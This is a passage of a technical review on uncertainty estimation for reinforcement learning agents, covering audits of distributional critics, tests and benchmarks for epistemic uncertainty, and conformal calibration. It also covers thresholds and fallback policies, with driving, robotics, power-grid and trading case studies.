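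The audit tested for risk trade-offs, where neither action is better at every quantile. It measured them as the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions minus the difference between their means. If one action returns 0 or 10 and another returns 2 or 12, the distance and the difference are both 2, so the result is zero and even a cautious agent should take the second action. If the second action instead returns 4 or 6, the distance is 4 and the means are equal, so the result is 4 and a cautious agent may choose differently from a bold one.

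Most of the strongest predicted trade-offs were false. Among the top 2% of states in each QR-DQN agent's ranking, the simulated returns refuted 84% of the predictions in Breakout, 84% in Seaquest and 66% in Asterix. The audit confirmed no trade-offs in the 735 QR-DQN states it covered, and the correlation between predicted and true trade-offs was about zero in every game. When Prasad shuffled the predictions among the audited states, the share refuted at the top of the ranking was 81%, compared with 79% for the real predictions, so the critics were no better than chance at locating risk.

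To check the audit itself, Prasad built a ten-step corridor where the agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed 0.5 and a gamble with the same mean. The agent can see the size of the gamble, which differs from step to step. The audit confirmed 97% of the predictions, with a correlation of 0.92. Quantile critics can therefore learn risk when it is large enough and easy to see.

The three games apparently contain almost no real trade-offs between the two best actions, so nearly every predicted trade-off had to be false. This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The audit also compares two actions, so it does not test whether the spread for a single action is right, which matters more for an alarm. But it is a serious warning about using CVaR to choose actions. In the states with the largest predicted trade-offs, the critic's cautious choice ranged from helpful to significantly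 worse than chance. Ensembles, risk-averse training and recalibration did not solve the problem.

Prasad's first two attempts at the audit gave convincing but wrong answers. In the first, each saved copy of the game included its random number generator, so every restart played out the same way and there appeared to be no risk. The second used only 200 restarts per action, few enough that two samples from the same distribution can easily appear to show a trade-off. Using a fixed threshold, it appeared to confirm two-thirds of the predictions. This can be corrected by splitting one action's restarts in half and measuring how large a trade-off appears between the halves by chance. The final audit used 9.6 million restarts and cost less than $9 in computing, so anyone with a suitable simulator can afford one.

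### Three tests for epistemic uncertainty

The most direct test compares epistemic uncertainty with the critic's actual error, which is the gap between its predicted value and the average of many real returns from the same state. A noisy task needs many runs from each state to make that average precise. For example, if returns have a standard deviation of 4, an average of 16 has a standard error of 1, which could hide most of the critic's error. Diaz-Bone and colleagues reported the result of this test as a correlation.

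Even a perfect uncertainty estimate does not correlate perfectly with the error. Suppose the critic's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in half the states and 3 in the other half, and the agent reports exactly these numbers. The correlation with the absolute error is only about 0.51, because a very uncertain prediction can still be right by luck. Dividing every estimate by ten also leaves the correlation unchanged, so a designer needs a separate test of scale, such as dividing each squared error by the predicted variance and averaging the results. The average should be close to 1, and an average of 100 would mean that the reported standard deviations are ten times too small.

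The second test is whether epistemic uncertainty falls as data accumulate. The designer freezes the policy, trains the critics on growing datasets, and measures their disagreement at a fixed set of states. The disagreement should fall at states the data cover and stay high elsewhere. The test needs both kinds of state, because an estimate that shrinks with training time regardless of the data would also fall at the covered states.

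The third test is whether the estimate is higher in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones, and researchers usually measure this with AUROC. If three familiar states have uncertainties of 1, 2 and 3 and two unfamiliar ones have 2.5 and 4, the unfamiliar state has the higher value in five of the six familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Like correlation, AUROC depends only on the ranking. It also treats every unfamiliar state as one the agent should flag, although the agent may handle some of them well.

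### Changing the noise and the data separately

An agent can pass all these tests and still confuse the two kinds of uncertainty. To check for this, a designer can add a known amount of noise to one copy of the task, withhold data in another, and see which uncertainty estimate changes in each.

Suppose an action's payoff has a variance of 1 and the agent has tried it 100 times. The average payoff then has a variance of 0.01, which is the epistemic part. With only ten of those trials, the epistemic estimate should rise to 0.1 and the aleatoric estimate should stay near 1. If the payoff's variance instead rises to 4 and the agent still has 100 trials, the aleatoric estimate should rise to 4 and the epistemic estimate to 0.04, because a noisier average is harder to learn. The agent would need 400 trials to keep the epistemic estimate at 0.01. A test that adds noise without adding data, and expects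 the epistemic estimate to stay the same, could therefore fail a method that works correctly.

Some change in the aleatoric estimate is acceptable when data are withheld, even though the test is aimed at the epistemic estimate. In the Beta example, exact updating on 36 more trials lowered the epistemic part and raised the aleatoric part somewhat.

The test should also add the noise at a later step, to check that the critic propagates its variance to earlier states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, independent noise with a variance of 4 in a reward nine steps away should add $4 \times 0.9^{18} \approx 0.6$ to the variance of the current return, which a critic that measures only one-step noise would miss.

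Prasad's corridor is a good example of the noise half of this test. In a version with smaller gambles, which added or subtracted as little as 0.05, the audit still confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs at every size. Prasad did not run a matching test with withheld data.

### Four methods on three control tasks

Charpentier and colleagues proposed the broadest set of tests for both uncertainties in reinforcement learning. They set four requirements:

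1. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in the same environment.
2. During training, an agent that samples its actions from the epistemic distribution should learn from less data than one that samples from the aleatoric distribution.
3. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training environment.
4. After training, epistemic sampling should also cope better with changed environments.

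The agent draws one possible return for each action from the aleatoric distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. Epistemic sampling works the same way, but each draw is a plausible value of the action's expected return.

Researchers added four uncertainty methods to DQN: dropout, an ensemble of 80 networks, deep kernel learning and the evidential network PostNet. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). They trained each method five times per task and saved 20 versions of the agent during training. They tested every version for ten episodes in the ordinary environment and ten in an out-of-distribution one, where random numbers from a standard normal distribution replaced the state at every step.

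| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | PostNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls during training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling learns faster | Yes | Yes | Cannot be tested | Yes |
| Detects very different environments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling copes better with change | Yes | Yes | Cannot be tested | Yes |

Deep kernel learning gives only one uncertainty, so it has no aleatoric distribution to sample from. With the other three methods, agents learned clearly faster using epistemic sampling than aleatoric sampling. PostNet's epistemic uncertainty fell during training, while the other methods' estimates rose or failed to settle. Charpentier and colleagues rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show the direction of change but not its size.

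Deep kernel learning and PostNet had very high AUROCs for the random states, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. The paper shows these scores only as curves. The researchers also tested milder changes, disturbing the states, actions or physics. Deep kernel learning and PostNet usually became more uncertain as the disturbance grew, but disturbed actions were the hardest case for every method.

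The results for the second and fourth requirements are weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. Aleatoric sampling chooses actions using sampled random variation in outcomes, which doesn't diminish with experience, so it is an easy strategy to beat. The random states in the detection test are also easy to recognise. A CartPole episode ends once the pole leans more than 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians, but about 79% of angles drawn from a standard normal distribution are larger than that in either direction. A detector using only the size of the pole's angle would therefore have an AUROC of at least 0.79 without a neural network. The random states also jump from step to step in ways that a real cart could not.

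This test is easy, so the poor results for dropout and the ensemble are informative. However, Charpentier and colleagues mention randomised priors without saying whether their own ensemble used them, and the members of an ensemble without priors can agree even where data are missing. The good results are less informative. The proofs behind them cover only inputs that grow without limit, not the ordinary values produced by a pole that is slightly heavier than usual. Charpentier had also helped to develop PostNet, so independent comparisons are especially useful.

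### Do other comparisons agree?

The ranking of uncertainty methods changes from one comparison to another. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the physics of simple control tasks and corrupted the images in a video game. Ensembles detected these changes best of the three methods they tried.

Newer comparisons of image classifiers also contradict Charpentier and colleagues' ranking. *probly* (2026) tested many methods on a large network trained to recognise photographs. Ensembles detected unfamiliar images better than a single ordinary network, and PostNet was among the worst methods. This result shows that success on random states is a poor guide to performance on realistic inputs, but not that PostNet would fail in a critic, because a classifier has fixed labels and far more complex inputs than the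 cart-and-pole task.

A method can also be good at one task and bad at another. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares fifteen methods. On one image dataset, the ensemble ranked first at choosing which examples to label next but eleventh at detecting images very different from the training images, with an AUROC of 0.551. The best detector, with an AUROC of 0.912, ranked ninth at choosing examples. Across the fifteen methods, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.26. Good results in exploration or data collection may therefore not carry over to detection, so a designer who wants an alarm for unfamiliar situations should test detection on the kinds of change the agent may meet.

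### Anomalies that develop over time

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, built harder detection tests. They distinguish sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment behaves. Earlier tests mostly added independent noise or a constant change such as stronger gravity, whereas a smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors in successive images.

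In these tests, the agent trains with noise that is independent from step to step. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise becomes correlated over time but keeps the same size. A critic that receives one observation at a time could hardly detect this change, because each noisy observation is about as likely after it as before. Better uncertainty estimates would not help unless the critic also received recent observations.

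PEDM, one of the detectors tested, uses an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and raises the anomaly score when the prediction is wrong. It had been the best method on earlier tests, but its average AUROC on the three new groups of tests was 0.51, 0.59 and 0.57. DEXTER, the detector proposed in the same study, computes hundreds of statistics from the last ten observations, such as peaks and correlations, and measures how easily random splits separate these statistics from those of normal data. It did best in 30 of 32 settings.

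On older tests with severe, sudden changes, PEDM was usually better. For strongly disturbed actions in CartPole, its AUROC was 0.98 and DEXTER's was 0.55. Nasvytis and colleagues also had each detector add up above-average anomaly scores over time and measured how quickly it responded. In the same CartPole test, PEDM responded after 1.7 steps and DEXTER after 69.4. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches.

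*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduced DEXTER's hundreds of statistics to two, the average of the last ten values and the similarity of the latest value to the others. The average is useful because correlated errors mostly don't cancel. Averaging ten independent errors gives a standard deviation 0.32 times that of a single error, but if each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, the factor is 0.92. In 24 settings with correlated noise, DEEDEE's AUROC was higher than DEXTER's in 16, lower in seven and equal in one. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

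None of these detectors uses the agent's critic, so their scores do not measure how well a critic estimates its epistemic uncertainty. The detectors are still the right baseline for a critic-based alarm. If two simple statistics detect a change better than an ensemble of 80 critics, the statistics are the better choice for that change. A critic should be better at identifying which unfamiliar situations affect the return, but these benchmarks do not test that.

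### Widening intervals with held-out errors

If a coverage test finds that intervals are too narrow, conformal calibration can widen them. It uses data held out from training and works with any critic. For a predicted interval, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ returns that the critic did not train on.
2. Give each one a score, the distance by which it falls outside its predicted interval. A return inside the interval gets a negative score, the distance to the nearer end.
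3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $(1-\delta)(n+1)$, rounded up, where $\delta$ is the share of misses the designer will accept.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that score.

Suppose the critic predicts an interval from 2 to 8. A return of 9.5 has a score of 1.5, and a return of 5 has a score of −3. With 99 held-out returns and $\delta = 0.1$, the correction is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the new interval runs from 1.3 to 8.7.

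The method works because a new score is equally likely to take any place in the order of all 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. With $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ as the new score and $\hat q$ as the correction, the guarantee is

$$1-\delta \;\le\; \Pr\left[\alpha_{\text{new}} \le \hat q\right] \;\le\; 1-\delta+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The guarantee requires the held-out and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. It does not require an accurate critic or normally distributed returns. The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal.

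The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If 95% of states are familiar and 5% are unfamiliar, coverage of 92% in the familiar states and 52% in the unfamiliar ones satisfies a 90% guarantee. Conformal calibration can correct the overall width of the intervals, but it cannot identify which states are unfamiliar to the agent.

*SentryVLA* (2026) applied this kind of correction to limits predicted for a robot controller. The data were expert demonstrations, split so that all frames from one demonstration stayed together. The predicted limits held in 94.4% of test cases before calibration and 95.0% afterwards, with a target of 95%. This was a favourable case because the limits were already nearly right and the calibration and test demonstrations came from the same source.

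In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), Aljaafari and colleagues describe a detector that uses an ensemble of generative networks to learn which transitions are normal. The detector uses a conformal threshold to flag transitions that the ensemble reconstructs badly. This threshold limits false alarms on normal transitions but does not guarantee that the detector will catch abnormal ones.

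### Calibration as a training goal

*Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal ideas to train an agent called CEQR-DQN. The agent combines a QR-DQN critic with an evidential network and chooses actions much as UA-DQN does.

The calibration is an extra term in the loss. It raises the 90% quantile if that quantile lies above only 80% of the targets in a training batch, and lowers it if it lies above too many. A second term keeps the intervals narrow. The evidential intervals should then cover 90% of the bootstrapped targets. However, the agent calibrates on the same data it trains on, so the argument about a new score's place in the order does not apply. Stutts and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage guarantee may not hold in reinforcement learning.

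Stutts and colleagues demonstrated calibration directly only on a one-dimensional curve. When they included test inputs outside the training range, coverage fell short of 90%, although epistemic uncertainty correctly rose for those inputs. In the MinAtar games, they compared scores over 25 training runs. CEQR-DQN's best episode beat UA-DQN's in four of the five games, for example by 199 to 95 in Seaquest. They switched off the setting that randomly repeats the agent's previous action, which removed one source of aleatoric uncertainty. The scores are good evidence that the agent explores well, but not that its intervals are calibrated, because they did not check how often the intervals contained the returns.

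### Calibration as a change of scale

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, uses held-out data more conventionally, in an offline agent that should be more pessimistic where its recordings are sparse. Raw disagreement between ensemble members is hard to interpret, because 0.5 may be large in one task and tiny in another. UNIQ therefore holds out 20% of the recorded transitions and measures how far the ensemble's average value $\bar V$ is from its own bootstrapped target:

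$$\alpha_i = \left|\,r_i + \gamma \bar V(s_i') - \bar V(s_i)\,\right|$$

UNIQ takes the 90th percentile of these errors, $\hat q$, and divides the ensemble's disagreement by it. If $\hat q$ is 2, a disagreement of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and if $\hat q$ is 0.25, the same disagreement becomes 2. When the result for a state is above 1, UNIQ treats the state as poorly covered and lowers its value estimate. It recomputes $\hat q$ every 5,000 training steps.

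Upadhyay describes $\hat q$ as a scale factor rather than a guarantee for each state, but argues in an appendix that the disagreement divided by $\hat q$ should exceed 1 in at most 10% of states like those in the data. This does not follow, because the conformal guarantee applies to the errors $\alpha_i$, not the disagreement, and the two can differ greatly in a random environment. If a coin toss decides between rewards of 10 and −10 and the episode then ends, a perfect critic predicts 0, so every error is 10 and $\hat q$ is 10. Dividing by $\hat q$ reduces a serious disagreement of 5 to 0.5, so the aleatoric uncertainty hides the epistemic uncertainty and the state counts as well covered.

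On nine walking and running datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2 points, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the agent it extends. The experiment meant to show the benefit of calibration is unconvincing because it changed two things at once. On one dataset, the full agent scored 59.3 and the agent without calibration scored 16.1, but only the uncalibrated agent had a separate penalty for disagreement switched on. With that penalty on, the calibrated agent scored only 13.7.

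### Why the guarantee weakens in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning data are sequential, so neighbouring cases are not independent. If 10,000 held-out states come from 50 episodes, they may provide little more information than 50 independent cases. UNIQ splits individual transitions at random, so a held-out transition's neighbours are usually in the training data. The held-out error then measures how well the critic fills gaps in familiar episodes, which is easier than predicting a new one. Keeping each episode entirely within one split, as *SentryVLA* does with demonstrations, prevents this leakage. Taking one state from each calibration episode also makes the cases independent, provided the episodes are.

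When targets are bootstrapped, an interval can cover 90% of the targets without covering 90% of the returns. If the critic's prediction differs from its target by 0.1 in the same direction at every step, each error looks small, but over a long episode they add up to a value error of $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

Calibrating on complete returns avoids this, but complete returns may be scarce or slow to collect. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) tests a compromise that uses up to five real rewards and the critic's estimate of the rest. With $\gamma = 0.9$, discounting shrinks an error in that estimate to 90% of its size after one reward and 59% after five. For each interval, the method also draws a small subsample of the held-out cases (200 out of 6,000 in one experiment), so the sampled cases are less likely to be close neighbours.

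A change of policy breaks the coverage guarantee even if the first two problems are solved. Returns depend on what the agent does next, so errors measured under one policy may not apply to another. The policy and the critic both change constantly during training, and Upadhyay accepts that coverage holds only at the moment of calibration. Calibration suits an agent that has finished training better, as long as its environment stays the same and nothing else takes over its actions.

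Upadhyay discusses two extensions that could help. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to held-out cases that the new policy is more likely to meet, but it cannot reweight situations that never appear in the held-out data. Online conformal prediction, due to Gibbs and Candès, adjusts the correction after every new outcome:

$$\hat q_{t+1} = \hat q_t + \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[\alpha_t > \hat q_t] - \delta\big)$$

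The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, each miss raises the correction by 0.9 and each success lowers it by 0.1, so the two balance when one outcome in ten is a miss. This keeps long-run coverage near the target even as conditions change. But the correction grows only after a miss, so it can't prevent a crash that happens on the first one.

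## Setting thresholds and switching to a fallback policy

An uncertainty estimate protects a deployed agent only if some rule connects it to the agent's behaviour. The usual rule sets one threshold for aleatoric uncertainty and one for epistemic uncertainty, and switches to a fallback policy when either estimate exceeds its threshold. This rule is easy to code, but choosing good thresholds and finding a fallback that is safe at the moment of the switch are much harder.

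### The rule at run time

Hoel and colleagues give their EQN agent this procedure for every time step:

1. Run all ensemble members on the current state and find the action with the highest average return.
2. Compute the aleatoric and epistemic variances of that action.
3. Compare each variance with its own threshold.
4. If both are below, take the action. Otherwise, follow the fallback policy for this step.

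The thresholds are standard deviations, so thresholds of 1.5 for aleatoric uncertainty and 1.0 for epistemic uncertainty allow variances of up to 2.25 and 1. The agent takes an action with an aleatoric variance of 1.8 and an epistemic variance of 0.3. If the variances are 0.5 and 4, it switches to the fallback policy, because exceeding either threshold is enough to trigger the switch.

*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) checks the epistemic uncertainty of every action, not only the highest-rated one. The agent takes the highest-rated action whose uncertainty is below a threshold, and uses the fallback only if there is none. If "go" is too uncertain but "cruise" is not, the agent cruises. This method uses the fallback less often, but the agent will take an action that it confidently predicts will cause a collision if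 every other action is too uncertain.

The EQN rule has a similar gap. If an agent will crash whatever it does, the outcome has no variance and well-trained ensemble members agree about it, so neither threshold is exceeded and the agent keeps control. A third threshold, on the predicted return, would close this gap. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, avoid it by training a robot's critic to predict the probability of a future safety violation. A recovery policy takes over if either that probability or the critic's epistemic uncertainty about it is too high.

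### Choosing thresholds from held-out episodes

The simplest method uses only data from normal operation. The designer runs the trained agent in episodes it did not train on, records both uncertainty estimates for every chosen action, and sets each threshold so that normal cases rarely exceed it. It is better to count false alarms by episode than by step, because a low rate per step can still affect many episodes. If 1% of normal steps exceeded the threshold and steps were independent, 63% of normal 100-step episodes would contain a false alarm. Neighbouring steps are similar, so the real figure is lower. To set a threshold by episode, the designer can take the highest value from each of 200 normal episodes and use the 191st smallest, which should give a false alarm in about 5% of normal episodes. Using a second threshold adds more false alarms.

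The designer also needs examples of failure, because normal episodes do not show how many dangers a threshold would miss. Shithil and Liu set their thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed trials per task. For a robot arm that plugs in a USB connector, they chose 0.65 for the predicted risk and 0.45 for the epistemic variance. The exact values were not critical, since changing both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 5% in this task and less than 9% in two simulated ones.

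Zhang set the threshold for a power-grid agent from harmful cases alone. The method collects held-out states where the agent does much worse than a reference controller, and places the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 10%, falls below it. This limits missed dangers but not false alarms, and it covers only the kinds of failure in the collection.

The thresholds also depend on the size of the rewards. Suppose the reward is 10 for crossing a junction and −10 for a collision, and the probability of a collision is 5%. The return then has a standard deviation of $20\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 4.4$ and a variance of 19. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the variance becomes 1,900 although the risk is the same, so the variance threshold has to be 100 times higher. The 2020 driving method divides the standard deviation of the members' Q-values by their mean,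 which cancels the scale. But this ratio becomes huge when the mean is near zero, and negative when the mean is negative, so every action with a negative mean would pass the threshold.

Retraining an agent can change the scale of its epistemic uncertainty estimates even if the rewards stay the same, so a threshold carried over from the old agent may be far too strict or too loose for the new one. Zhang recalibrated the threshold for each trained model because the raw epistemic estimates of separately trained ensembles are not comparable.

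Thresholds can also become outdated when the environment changes. In a trading test by Qin and colleagues, the agent switched to the conservative fallback more often as the market data moved further from the training period. More frequent switching may be the right response to an unfamiliar market, so the designer should probably retrain the agent before loosening the threshold.

### A truck at a junction with blocked views

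Hoel and colleagues tested their thresholds in a traffic simulator. The agent drives a 12-metre truck that starts 200 metres from a junction at 15 metres per second and must give way to crossing cars, some of them hidden from view. Every second, the agent chooses to stop at the line, keep its speed or go. It receives a reward of 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or a near miss. The cars do not react to the truck, which makes collisions more common than on a real road and differences between agents easier to measure. An episode ends after 100 seconds if the truck has not crossed.

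The EQN agent had ten members, and its fallback was to stop. Hoel and colleagues trained each type of agent five times and tested every trained agent on the same 1,000 new episodes. These are the average results in dense traffic:

| Agent | Aleatoric threshold | Epistemic threshold | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | none | none | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| IQN | none | none | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
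| Ensemble with random priors | none | none | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| EQN | none | none | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN | 3.0 | none | 0.6% | 33.8 s |
| EQN | 2.0 | none | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| EQN | 1.5 | none | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN | 1.0 | none | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

In the last three rows, adding the epistemic threshold to an aleatoric threshold of 1.5 removed the remaining collisions and increased the time by only 1.7 seconds. Tightening the aleatoric threshold to 1.0 instead also removed them, but increased the time by 23.9 seconds. Hoel and colleagues conclude that the epistemic threshold also detects situations within the training distribution that the agent has seldom met.

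Some of the delay from a strict aleatoric threshold is probably unrelated to collision risk. With the discount factor of 0.95 used here, a crossing reward of 10 is worth 7.7 if it arrives in five seconds and 1.3 if it arrives in 40. If both are equally likely, the return has a standard deviation of 3.2 even with no risk of a collision. The agent may therefore hand over to the fallback policy only because the waiting time is uncertain.

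The aleatoric estimate also misses rare collisions. It uses 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest at about 3%, so the threshold cannot catch a 2% collision risk, even if every crossing carries that risk.

Zero collisions in 1,000 independent episodes would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%. Five agents drove the same episodes, which tightens this bound somewhat, but less than 5,000 separate episodes would. Hoel and colleagues tested all the thresholds on the same episodes, so a designer who picked the best pair of thresholds from their table should expect slightly worse results on new episodes.

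The epistemic threshold was tested in unfamiliar traffic by raising the cars' maximum speed in steps from 15 to 25 metres per second. The truck started near the junction with a clear view, so hidden cars played no part. Without a threshold, collisions increased sharply with the cars' speed. A strict threshold kept them near zero, but more episodes ran out of time because the truck kept waiting. In one episode, a car approached at 23 metres per second, and the ensemble members' value estimates for "go" had a variance of 57.8. The agent without a threshold drove out and hit the car, while the agent with a threshold set at a standard deviation of 4 (a variance of 16) waited. These results are good evidence that the ensemble can detect cars that are too fast, but speed was the only unfamiliar feature in the test.

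The ensemble detected the faster cars well only if it had enough members and strong enough priors. These settings seemed to matter much less in ordinary traffic, where collision rates stayed between 1.5% and 3.0% for prior scales from 0 to 1,000 and for ensembles of 3 to 30 members. The agent without priors had the shortest crossing time, 29.4 seconds. A designer who chose the settings for speed in ordinary traffic could therefore end up with an ensemble that detects unfamiliar traffic poorly.

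Estimating uncertainty also slowed training. On a desktop computer, DQN took 12 hours, IQN 24, the ensemble with priors 72 and EQN 96. Hoel and colleagues had not optimised their code and expected these times could fall considerably.

### Thresholds or risk-averse training?

A designer can also make the agent cautious during training, by having it maximise CVaR (the average of its worst outcomes) instead of its mean return. Hoel and colleagues tried both approaches with IQN in dense traffic. Their figures slightly favour thresholds, though they describe the results as similar. At a collision rate of 0.2%, the agent with an aleatoric threshold took 39.2 seconds per crossing and the risk-averse agent took 45.0. At 0.5–0.6%, they took 34.7 and 37.0 seconds.

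The designer can also change a threshold without retraining the agent. But a threshold needs a fallback policy, and in some environments, such as most Atari games, there is no known safe one. The threshold also relies on predictions that assume the agent will never switch to the fallback.

Risk-averse training can teach the agent to prepare for danger. In sparse traffic, the ordinary IQN agent drove through at full speed and collided in 10.8% of episodes. The risk-averse agent slowed down where its view was blocked, so that it could still stop if a car appeared. This cut collisions to 0.1% but raised the crossing time from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds. A threshold rule has no comparable way to learn the benefit of slowing down early. An agent trained to be cautious can still use an epistemic threshold for situations outside its training.

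### When stopping is the dangerous action

The truck's fallback is to stop, but only if it can still brake before the line, because stopping in the junction can cause a crash. Otherwise, the truck takes the agent's recommended action, however uncertain the agent is. At its full speed of 15 metres per second and maximum braking of 3 metres per second squared, the truck needs $15^2/(2 \times 3) = 37.5$ metres to stop, so the thresholds have no effect once it is closer than that to the line. The warning has to come earlier, which is a strong reason to use an epistemic estimate that includes later steps.

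A fallback policy can lack training for the situations that trigger it. Shithil and Liu trained their recovery policy on 200 recoveries that a person guided by remote control, all starting close to known kinds of failure. The policy may lack data in the same states as the critic. Its training reward also depends only on predicted risk, so it does not discourage moving to another unfamiliar state that the critic wrongly rates as safe.

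Even so, adding the epistemic trigger to the risk trigger helped considerably on the real robot. Shithil and Liu ran three training sessions of three hours for each method and counted events such as excessive force or contact with a forbidden area.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery triggered by risk | 32 | 66% |
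| Recovery triggered by risk or epistemic uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The critic detected 82% of unsafe trials in familiar conditions, but only 57% with unfamiliar objects nearby and the cable in a new position. It produces both of its estimates in one pass, which took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble. Either method was fast enough, since the robot made only ten decisions a second.

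Hand-written fallbacks don't depend on training data, but they can still be unsuited to the situation in which they take over. *SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad et al., 2026) tested one on a simulated laboratory robot that handles glassware. The robot imitates human demonstrations and has no critic, so the method measures uncertainty as the disagreement between several policies about the next movement. When disagreement stays high for long enough, a rule-based controller finishes the task. With five policies, this raised the success rate for moving a vial between instruments from 63.7% to as much as 98.3%. In a simpler lifting task, however, the controller sometimes took over at a bad moment and tipped the object over.

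The hardest task was inserting a vial into a rack. With ten policies, the fallback raised the success rate only from 55.0% to 67.3% at best, and it did not reduce the rate of dropped or tipped vials. Sometimes the robot had already released the vial at a slight angle, which no controller could undo. In other cases the vial sat badly in the rack but the policies agreed, so the system did not switch to the fallback. Jones and colleagues also ran the system on a physical arm but did not report a success rate.

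Too much caution also misses gains, which a test that counts only avoided losses would not show. Qin and colleagues' fallback never opens a trading position. It holds the current one and closes it if the trade loses more than 5%. On six months of Bitcoin data, their system returned 76.9%, and its largest fall from a previous peak was 23.5%. The most profitable rival returned 33.4%, with a largest fall of 42.6%. On another currency, however, their system returned 18.4%, while a rival without this safeguard returned 220.4%. The systems also differ in how they trade, so the fallback does not explain the whole gap.

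### Delays that prevent rapid switching

If the uncertainty fluctuates around a threshold, control can switch between the agent and the fallback policy at every step. The truck could brake and accelerate in alternate seconds, even though each decision follows the rule. Shithil and Liu saw repeated switching early in training, when the robot kept proposing actions that the critic rejected.

One remedy is to require several high readings before switching. Jones and colleagues set their strictest threshold at the 90th percentile of the disagreement in successful trials and varied how many of the last nine or ten readings had to exceed it. They scored each setting with F1, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct. For the lifting task, requiring one high reading gave an F1 of 0.67, the same score that an alarm that always sounds would get if half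 the trials failed. Requiring eight gave 0.90, and requiring all ten gave 0.84. At 50 decisions a second, waiting for eight readings takes about 0.16 seconds. The same rule would delay the truck's response by eight seconds, so a designer should choose the delay in seconds and then convert it to a number of readings.

Another remedy is to make switching back harder than switching away. If the fallback starts when the epistemic uncertainty estimate exceeds 4 and ends only when it drops below 2, an estimate that wavers between 3.9 and 4.1 causes one switch instead of dozens. A designer can also set minimum times between switches. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this with a commitment period and a cooldown period for a driving agent that takes expert advice during training.

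Delaying the switch back to the agent is usually safer than delaying the switch to the fallback policy. The fallback should be able to start immediately when uncertainty is extreme, even if moderate uncertainty must persist for a while before triggering it.

### How much a power-grid agent gained from its fallback

Zhang gives the most detailed figures on when a critic's epistemic uncertainty should trigger a fallback. The main test simulates a European low-voltage network with 907 connection points, where the agent sets 286 controls every hour. The fallback is an optimisation program that uses the network's equations to find the cheapest settings within the safety limits. Unlike a learned fallback, it needs no training data, but it optimises each hour separately, so it cannot charge batteries before the evening peak.

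The unfamiliar test cases included noisy and falsified measurements, sudden surges in demand, and real consumption data from London households. Ensembles of 5 to 11 critics detected them with AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.986. Four standard anomaly detectors, which look for unusual patterns in the actor's internal features, scored between 0.967 and 0.977, so the critics added very little for detection alone.

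The critics were much better than the four detectors at identifying which unfamiliar cases were harmful. The rank correlation between epistemic uncertainty and lost reward was 0.61 for the critics and slightly negative for all four detectors. The correlation with violations of the network's limits was 0.46 for the critics and at most 0.11 for the detectors. This is the best evidence so far for basing an alarm on the critic.

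With the threshold set to miss 10% of harmful calibration states, the agent used the fallback in 75.8% of held-out episodes. This removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in harmful states, compared with the reference controller. With the threshold set to miss 20%, the agent used the fallback in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess.

These results look less impressive compared with random switching. If the fallback works equally well everywhere, handing over a random 75.8% of episodes would remove about 76% of the excess cost. On that assumption, the uncertainty estimate contributed about 18 percentage points at the stricter setting and 26 at the looser one. That is a real gain, but Zhang is generous in calling the handovers "targeted" when they occur in most episodes.

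### A verified safety layer under the learned monitor

All the thresholds so far rely on learned networks, which can be wrong even when their estimated uncertainty is low. The Simplex architecture, which is older than deep reinforcement learning, avoids this problem by checking the physical state of the system instead. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems in hardware.

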